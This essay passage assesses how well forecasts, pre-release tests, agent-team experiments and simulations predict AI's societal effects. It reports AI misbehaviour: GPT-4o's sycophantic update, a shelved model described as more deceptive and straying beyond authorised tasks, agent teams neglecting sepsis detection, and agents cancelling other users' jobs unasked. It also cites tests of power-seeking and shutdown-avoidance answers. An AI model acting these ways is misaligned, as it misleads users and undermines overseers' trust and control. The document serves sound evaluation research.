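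The capability forecasts were mostly close, helped a little by OpenAI's o3 model, which raised two of the starting scores while the survey was open. The forecasts about the wider world were much further off. They were too low for revenue, which ended the year almost twice as high as people expected, and too high for public concern, which hardly moved. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that applying the growth many respondents assumed to the correct figure would still have given at most about $19 billion. Epoch AI suspects that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

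Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models could help create biological, chemical or nuclear threats. The median estimate was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help. Experts can therefore misjudge a capability on which a release threshold depends, which is a reason to measure it.

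The same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks experts for new forecasts every month. In the first results, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares a number of the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. Benjamin Todd is a member of the panel and chose which forecasts to discuss, so his tally is less reliable than a full scoring would be. The errors he lists differ from one link of the chain to the next:

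- **Capability.** Todd's own forecast, higher than most, was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September.
- **Revenue.** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion in July.
- **Use at work.** Most panellists expected workers to use AI in 4% of their hours by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The measure comes from a national survey that Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, describe.
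- **The whole economy.** Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and none has appeared.

The last item looks like a success, but a forecast of no change would also have been right. If forecasters underestimated what models could do and still got the economic effect right, they must have overestimated how quickly a given capability would change the economy, and the two errors cancelled out. Someone who had known in early 2025 exactly how good the models of 2026 would be might therefore have forecast employment less accurately. A perfect capability evaluation could likewise make a forecast less accurate if assessors kept their old assumptions about how capabilities lead to societal effects.

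In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer, asking its panel how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. One revision proves little, but if the forecasts keep moving in the same direction, the forecasters could have anticipated the later changes and made them at the start.

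### AI systems as forecasters

Better forecasters may now be available, because AI systems have almost caught up with the best human forecasters. Forecasts of yes-or-no events are usually graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters scored 0.081 in October 2025 and the leading language model scored 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of work by the forecasting platform Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'.

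The superforecasters on ForecastBench last answered questions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate their performance. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems with a human baseline that is no longer updated. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute lists the problem among its caveats.

Metaculus avoids it by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the outcome as a head-to-head score, where zero means a tie. The team of the ten best AI systems trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap well within the range of chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system. In the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, AI systems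 held five of the top ten places in August, as de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes. (Robert de Neufville works with a company that makes one of them.)

Such systems could raise the predictive ceiling only if they had more information, because a better forecaster with the same information can only get closer to the ceiling. On some ForecastBench questions, entrants can see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August 2026 none of 527 entrants, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price they were given. The market may already have used most of the available information, or everyone may have missed the same evidence.

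AI systems might still raise the limit on forecast accuracy, because they can collect more information than a person has time for. The Metaculus review describes a live test in which removing a system's access to search made its Brier score 3.6 times worse. Before a model's release, an AI forecaster could read thousands of company reports, but they wouldn't cover decisions that haven't been made yet.

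Most of these contests also use ordinary questions, such as "Will unemployment rise next year?", whereas a developer needs answers to conditional ones, such as "If the company releases the model, will unemployment rise?" *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. Experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved since, but were still behind the best superforecasters.

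Even a perfect conditional forecast may mislead a developer. Suppose booms and slumps are equally likely, and the company releases its model in 80% of booms but only 20% of slumps. Unemployment rises in 10% of booms and 60% of slumps, and the model has no effect on it at all. The chance of a rise is then 20% if the company releases the model and 50% if it doesn't:

$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.2, \qquad 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.5$$

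Both forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes a model with no effect appear to reduce unemployment. The developer needs a causal forecast, which compares outcomes with and without release under the same economic conditions. AI systems can produce separate forecasts for hundreds of combinations of conditions at low cost, but Alexander knows of no study of how well this works. Since nobody can rerun history to check, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. This applies the logic of Music Lab to simulated civilisations instead of songs.

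AI forecasters are also poor at predicting developments in AI. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, the best forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, months before it apparently did.

### Jobs: from exposed tasks to employment

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock called a task exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, could at least halve the time needed to do it without lowering quality. They estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half exposed. They did not predict how fast employers would adopt the technology or whether it would replace workers.

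Readers can easily mistake such a score for a forecast of job losses. Suppose a share s of the working time in an occupation goes on exposed tasks, and AI halves the time these take. The labour needed for each unit of output falls from 1 to 1 − s/2. If labour is the only cost and prices fall by the same proportion, customers buy more. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. Employment, as a multiple of its old level, becomes

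$$\left(1-\frac{s}{2}\right)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

If half of an occupation's time is exposed, employment falls by 13% when ε is 0.5, stays the same when ε is 1, and rises by a third when ε is 2, even though the exposure score is the same in all three cases. The effect also depends on the speed of adoption. If adoption has so far cut the labour needed by only 5% instead of 25%, employment falls by about 2.5% when ε is 0.5, which would be hard to see in employment data.

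In real occupations, faster work on some tasks can make the remaining ones more valuable. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) notes that, partly for this reason, standard economic models do not determine even the direction of the short-run effect on employment. The forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 is a familiar example of overlooking the remaining tasks. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that grades prominent predictions, marks it as missed.

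Data from 2026 give some support to using exposure scores to identify which jobs AI might affect. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in an August paper, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. According to a November account by Head Topics, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

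The Canadian result is a reason for caution about the other two. A weak economy can hurt new entrants everywhere, and exposed occupations may have had problems unrelated to AI. A gap between groups also doesn't measure the national total, because it can widen when young people move from exposed jobs into less exposed ones. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* reports that most firms in the bank's region expected little or no AI-related change in staffing over the next year, though many expected to need different skills.

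A forecaster using only exposure scores could have listed the occupations to watch. The scores don't account for age, so the forecaster would have had no reason to expect any effect to appear first among people looking for their first job.

### Elections: a warning that came early

In January 2024, before national elections in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Generative AI was one of the main reasons for the ranking. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found that half had no deceptive intent, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

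The flood of persuasive fakes that many people had feared did not appear in 2024, but that doesn't by itself make the warning wrong. The warning may have been a performative prediction, one that influences the outcome it forecasts, if it led platforms and officials to take precautions. A count of fakes also doesn't measure their effect on votes.

Campaigns began using AI-generated ads heavily in the US midterm elections of November 2026. They and their allies spent $187 million promoting such ads, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to a count that Nieman Lab reported that month. Groups affiliated with the Republicans ran about 90% of the ads. Many were openly partisan and used AI images in place of stock footage, but some were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Fortune reported in October that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos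 made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it.

A forecaster who warned in 2023 of widespread AI content in American campaigns would thus have been right about its use but at least one election too early. These figures show how much campaigns paid to promote the ads and do not measure how many votes the ads moved. Estimating that would require comparing voters who saw the ads with similar voters who did not.

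### Direction, size, timing and place

Forecasters were most accurate about the direction of change, at least where a strong trend already existed. Nearly everyone correctly expected benchmark scores, revenue and use at work to rise. Direction is much less certain when some causes raise an outcome and others lower it, as with employment. Personal relationships may be another such case. In LEAP's spring survey, 68% of experts expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 51% of superforecasters.

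Estimates of size were much weaker, even one year ahead, as in the revenue forecasts. Asking a single expert also conceals much of the uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues analysed LEAP's forecasts and found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation, while the experts' own stated uncertainty made up the rest.

Forecasts of timing have perhaps the worst record. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054, almost three decades too late. The leaders of AI companies instead expected progress too soon, and Todd estimates that what they said would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that many readers found extreme, has been one of the more accurate forecasts, with events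 moving 70–90% as fast as it described. The warnings about radiology and elections came too early. Forecasters have tended to expect new capabilities too late and their social consequences too soon, so adding a fixed delay to every forecast would not correct both errors.

Forecasts of which groups or sectors an effect would reach first were moderately accurate when they were based on what the technology can do. Measures of task exposure identified occupations where young people's employment later weakened in the United States and France. They could not show who within those occupations would be affected, because that depended on whether employers dismissed existing staff or stopped hiring.

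## Tests before release, checked against behaviour in use

Developers usually release a frontier model with a system card, a document that describes the model and reports test results. Those results help forecast societal effects only if the developer tested something relevant and the model behaves in use as it did in the tests.

### What developers report about social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outside researchers. They looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a topic it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result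 with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. The search method probably accounts for some of this gap. The researchers searched for outside evaluations topic by topic, so they didn't score a paper on topics it omitted, but they gave a developer's report 0 for every topic it omitted. Still, the developers' scores are low in themselves, and some have fallen. For environmental costs, the average fell from 2.25 for four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for eleven models released three years later. One interviewee told the researchers that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate.

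A report could score 3 on all seven of these topics without estimating any societal effect, since they all concern the model itself or how the developer made it. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on trust, inequality and employment because these depend on how people deploy the model.

A claim about society must name a quantity, a population and a date if someone is to check it later. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania gives a quantity and a population, and the company could turn it into a forecast by predicting the figure for six months after its next release. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes the sensible caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, but this describes the limits of the tests, and no later statistic on mental health or employment could prove it wrong.

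### Rare behaviour at the scale of deployment

Even a test of the right behaviour can miss failures, because test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries and a popular model may answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast failures at the larger scale from tests at the smaller one.

The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate it by sending the same query many times. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still produce the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts, so the tester learns much more from this estimate than from a single refusal.

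Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives rough estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000), but a developer that expects 100,000 queries needs Q(100,000). To reach it, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score that rises with p:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

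They then plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. The statistics of extreme values give reason to expect a straight line among the highest scores, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it. In terms of Q(n), a straight line means that

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where the fit determines the constants C and k.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ (one in a million), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000). Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The developer should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to elicit the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, even though the worst query in the test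 did so about once in 10,000 attempts.

A harmful behaviour that any single query is very unlikely to elicit can become likely over many queries. If a model receives a million queries and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance that at least one elicits it is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases,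 compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

These forecasts estimated the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but often tiny. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole replies and counted any that contained a key word from the instructions. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. The method also did well on a different problem, in which a model was given one of 100,000 job descriptions and answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

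The method assumes that queries in testing and in use come from the same source. This held in the experiments, where another language model wrote both sets from the same instructions. But real attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or from a small trial, which would help where people's habits are stable. Their simulated deployments had at most 500,000 queries, so the method's accuracy over billions of queries is also unknown.

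The method gives developers a forecast of a model's outputs, with an error they can measure. But testers have to name a behaviour before they can measure how often queries elicit it.

### An update that passed and a model that failed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it too agreeable. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests OpenAI ran before the release.

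OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small share of users given the new version in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, as this kind of flattery is known. The company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It later concluded that training the update more heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

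The trial's result probably held after release on the measure it used, since people often like a flattering reply. A larger trial would have given OpenAI more confidence in the same mistaken decision. Extrapolating rare failures would not have helped either, because the flattery was common and nobody was measuring it. The testers' impression was the useful evidence, but OpenAI gave it little weight because it had no score.

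OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The same flattering reply does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone choosing a title for a poem. The harm from flattering replies therefore depended partly on a change in how people used ChatGPT, which tests of the model could not detect.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had been more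 deceptive than earlier ones and had struggled to stay within the tasks users authorised.

Tests of outputs succeeded here, because they measured the behaviour that worried OpenAI and the company acted on the results. But OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can check how it would have affected its users. We also can't calculate an error rate from these two cases. That would require a list of every model that passed its tests and then caused trouble, and of every model that failed but would have been harmless.

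### Teams of agents

Most of these tests involve one model and one user. Companies increasingly assign work to teams of agents, which are copies of a model that have separate roles and pass work to one another. A developer might expect a team to be as careful as its members.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No software could do both, so the models had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so even treating 27 of the sick patients and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per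 patient.

Teams chose the money more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a manager and eight programmers wrote it than when one agent did. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the other two.

On the other programming task, writing a news recommender that balanced page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Anyone who had seen only the previous task might have concluded that more capable models form less careful teams. So neither a single-agent test nor a team's result on a different task predicted how a team would behave.

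Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Teams less often tried out the finished software on patient records, noticed that it was missing cases, or fixed it when they noticed. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the estimated gap, averaged over the models, from 24 points to 4. This explanation is plausible but not certain. The researchers had another Claude model identify the behaviours in the agents' transcripts and told it how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to support each one with a quotation. The same behaviours explained the gap in the news task less well.

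Agents reviewing each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that had authority to fix any part of the software. On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

Agents that work for different people can fail in other ways. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own, using 77 scenarios and five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers had to share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, and a team whose members could message each other achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%.

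As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking. In another setting, agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic. Some Claude agents offered patients a waiting list or self-care advice when they should have moved a routine appointment.

Simple changes removed much of the shortfall, though each setting needed a different one. At the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. How customers organise their agents can affect the outcome as much as the choice of model. Before release, a developer can test several arrangements but cannot know which ones its customers will adopt.

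Some failures occur without any coordination between agents. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between routes after receiving a routing tip. Adding one sentence warning that others might follow the tip raised the average journey time from 64 to 95 minutes. The agents avoided the road that others might crowd, leaving it nearly empty, and filled the alternative. Any one agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching.

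Avoiding a road that others may take is reasonable for one driver. The delay arises because copies of the same model reason alike, so testing a single agent would not have revealed it. Agents from the two other model families that the researchers tried shifted in the same direction but did not all end up on one road. Such correlation between users makes totals hard to forecast, but in this case a developer can measure it before release by testing many agents together.

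### Simulated societies

A more ambitious idea is to simulate the people as well. An assessor could give each of thousands of language-model agents a name, an age and an occupation, let them interact, then introduce a change and observe what follows. This costs far less than an experiment with people, and the assessor can rerun it as often as needed.

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) report one of the more favourable results in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. They built a simulated version of Twitter with 13,835 agents and tried several ways to interest them in reliable news. In an ordinary feed of 40 posts, 1.1% of the agents' actions, such as likes and comments, involved news. Replacing two posts with news raised that share to 7.6%, and replacing four raised it to 12.0%. Placing two news posts at or near the top of the feed raised it to 40.8%.

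An earlier study with people, which also added news to feeds, found an effect in the same direction and a similar gain per unit of added news, although it measured how much news people watched and the simulation counted interactions such as likes and comments. Li and colleagues did not compare their largest effect, from moving news to the top, with human data. There is reason to be cautious about that effect, since most models in the language-model rerun of Music Lab did not share people's preference for items near the top of a list. Li and colleagues also dropped more than 1,000 agents that never reacted to any post, whereas real platforms have many users who only read.

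Comparisons over longer interactions are less encouraging. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve small open-weight models through games often used in studies of people. In the public-goods game, four players receive 20 points each round and choose how many to put into a common pot. Each player gets back 0.4 points for every point in the pot, so the group gains if everyone gives, but each player does better by keeping their points. People typically give about half their points at first and about 15% by the tenth round.

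Eight of the eleven models with enough data gave about as much as people did at the start, but none did at the end. Seven gave more at the end than at the start. In a much older kind of simulation, where each agent follows a fixed rule and gives more when others do, giving fell from 48% to 7%, reproducing the human decline. Checking only the models' first moves would have missed their failure to match this decline, which matters because forecasters care mostly about where a society ends up.

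Agents may also reproduce well-known results from memory. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, but people tend to reject offers below about a third anyway. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the responder received 40 points for rejecting. A responder trying to maximize points would then reject every offer below 40, but only one of the twelve models consistently did. Another model rejected offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the usual human threshold in the original game rather than the new payoff.

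The memory problem matters for forecasting because a new frontier model creates conditions that no published experiment has covered. Newer models may handle such changes better. Of the twelve models tested, the only one that responded correctly to the new payoff was also the only one trained to reason through problems, and all twelve were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

Another weakness of larger models is their sensitivity to wording. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. With GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 98% when the agents' character description was written plainly and 23% when the same description was written in a more descriptive style. The largest difference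 between formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8 for DeepSeek's model.

Interaction can magnify such differences. The change of style altered GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents that followed fixed rules, compared with 75 when two copies played each other. An assessor can guard against this by running a simulation with many wordings and trusting only the conclusions that hold across all of them, though those conclusions may still be wrong about people.

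A simulation also needs the right rules. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the values and costs of four buyers and four sellers the same under five trading systems. When a central system collected and matched all bids, the agents achieved 89% of the possible gains from trade. When they bargained in random pairs, they achieved 56%. Google's Gemini model achieved 100% with central matching and 35% in a continuous auction, where agents arrive one by one and can accept an existing offer or post their own.

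Real markets also work differently under different rules, so this sensitivity is not a defect in itself. But it means that realistic agents are not enough, as *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues. To simulate how employers will respond to a new model, an assessor would have to know how they set budgets, who can approve a dismissal and what they can see of their competitors' plans. A social-media company writes most of the equivalent rules for its own platform. Simulations are therefore more promising for comparing two designs of a feed than for estimating job losses. In both cases they can suggest effects to look for, but the evidence so far gives little reason to trust their estimates of how large those effects will be.

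### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against assessing safety by examining the model alone, because whether an output is harmful usually depends on its context. Someone who asks for a persuasive email to a bank's customers may work in the bank's marketing department or may be planning a fraud. The text can be identical in both cases, because the harm lies in the link that the sender adds later. A model given only the request therefore can't help honest users without also helping some criminals. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email filters, and that assessors should measure how much a model adds to what criminals can already do.

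The same reasoning applies to harm that nobody intends. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* considers a rail company that uses an AI tool to rank job applicants. Recruiters with little time may look only at the top of the list, so a small difference in scores can decide who gets an interview. A test of the model's fairness would not include the recruiters' workload. The paper recommends that assessors write down each pathway to harm like this one and mark which parts they can check from the model's outputs and which require observation in the workplace.

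The results on teams strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since the same model produced careful or careless work depending on whether one agent had authority over the whole task. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the other systems it interacts with, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

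The argument is weaker where a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the user's intentions then make no difference. But a capability evaluation covers only the tools and arrangements that the assessors tried. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a study in which adversaries completed harmful tasks by combining individually safe models, neither of which could do the tasks reliably alone.

The argument also matters less for faults that appear in many contexts, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update. An email filter cannot protect users from a chatbot that endorses their bad ideas, but the developer can retrain or withdraw the model.

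In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that it is still worth reasoning about a model's societal effects before anyone has used it, even though context matters so much. Lazar accepts that people are poor at predicting complex social outcomes, and lists failures such as the expectation that AI-generated content would by itself destroy democratic institutions. The essay recommends asking a more limited question, which is what hazards and opportunities would arise under today's institutions if AI systems gained certain plausible abilities.

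The answers describe what tends to happen under certain conditions. For example, a few large platforms already have considerable power over their users, and Lazar expects capable AI agents to concentrate power further if they reach people mainly through those platforms. Competition or regulation could push the other way, so this isn't a prediction that power will become more concentrated overall. But developers or governments could change how the agents reach people in advance.

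Lazar restricts this kind of reasoning to the "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from current technology and institutions. Beyond it, people can only guess at both the system and its surroundings, and there is nothing yet to redesign. The essay's main example of success is research on biased algorithms. Researchers warned early that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and Lazar credits those warnings with limiting the harm. That may be right, but when people act on a warning, the outcome alone can't show whether the warning limited the harm.

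Lazar's essay disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how quickly new technology spreads, but it does not directly answer the claim that safety is not a property of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that new technology takes a long time to move from research into widespread use, which would leave more time to wait and respond. Lazar replies that software companies can deliver a new model to billions of people with an update. The evidence since then suggests that Lazar is right about how quickly models reach users, and that Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly the economy changes in response. The GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT's users within days, and its faults appeared almost at once. Employment and output across the whole economy have changed far more slowly than the models have.

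Once people act on a model's outputs, the effects begin to depend mainly on context, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest there. An assessor can still reason, as Lazar proposes, about how an institution might respond, and list hazards to watch for. The assessor could use this reasoning to warn a hospital that a team of agents may neglect the safety of the whole system, but not to forecast for a government how many hospitals will use such teams or how many patients will suffer.

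Even the list of hazards for a whole society depends on institutions staying roughly as they are. Lazar judged in April 2025 that social structures were stable enough, and future AI similar enough to current systems, for the method to cover AI that transforms most of society. The assumption of stability is reasonable for a model that changes how people write emails, but it is hardest to defend for one that could replace much of a profession within a few years, because the employers, unions and laws that an assessor treats as fixed would also be changing.

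## Staggered introductions of technology: what partial release can reveal

Assessors who cannot predict how institutions will respond to a technology can sometimes observe how a few respond before it reaches the rest. When some people or places get a technology before others, outcomes among those without it show roughly what would have happened to the early recipients if they hadn't received it.

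### How the comparison works

Suppose that 40 schools get an AI tutor in September and another 40 get it a year later. Over that year, average marks rise from 60 to 66 in the early schools and from 55 to 59 in the later ones. Comparing the two groups at the end of the year suggests that the tutor adds 7 marks, but the early schools started 5 marks ahead. Comparing the early schools with their own past suggests 6 marks, but marks also rose by 4 in schools without the tutor. The usual method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from the other:

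$$(66-60)-(59-55)=2$$

The answer is right only if marks in the early schools would also have risen by 4 without the tutor. This parallel trends assumption allows the groups to start at different levels, but requires that they would have changed by the same amount without the technology. If the early schools volunteered because ambitious new heads were already raising marks by 6 a year, the tutor added nothing. Researchers look for such differences in the years before the introduction, though groups with similar trends until then could still have diverged afterwards. Drawing lots for the order protects better against this problem, because then only chance can make the groups differ.

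Other things can spoil the comparison. The early schools might adopt a new textbook in the same month as the tutor. The later schools might change because they expect the tutor, for instance by not replacing a teacher who leaves. Or the tutor might affect schools that don't have it, perhaps by attracting their best pupils to schools that do.

### Facebook's spread across American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted colleges in groups, and students needed an email address from an admitted college to join. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses this staggered introduction to estimate Facebook's effect on students. It combines the dates on which 775 colleges gained access with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health from 2000 to 2008.

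Facebook opened to more selective colleges first, partly because its servers could handle a limited number of users and partly to keep the site exclusive. Students at the earliest colleges already reported worse mental health before Facebook arrived, so a simple comparison would have made this existing difference look like an effect of Facebook. But in the years before Facebook, mental health at early and late colleges had followed similar trends.

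After Facebook's arrival, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, or to about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The effect was larger for students who might compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those living off campus.

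A standard difference-in-differences analysis can give the wrong estimate when an effect grows over time, because some of its comparisons are with places that already have the technology. Suppose Facebook worsens a college's score by 1 point in the first year and by another point in the second. If a second college gets Facebook a year after the first, both scores worsen by 1 point that year, and comparing them shows no effect. Braghieri and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with methods that compare only with colleges still without Facebook, and the harmful effect remained. They also compared students at the same college who had had access for different lengths of time, which doesn't require assuming parallel trends between colleges. The effect seemed to grow with exposure.

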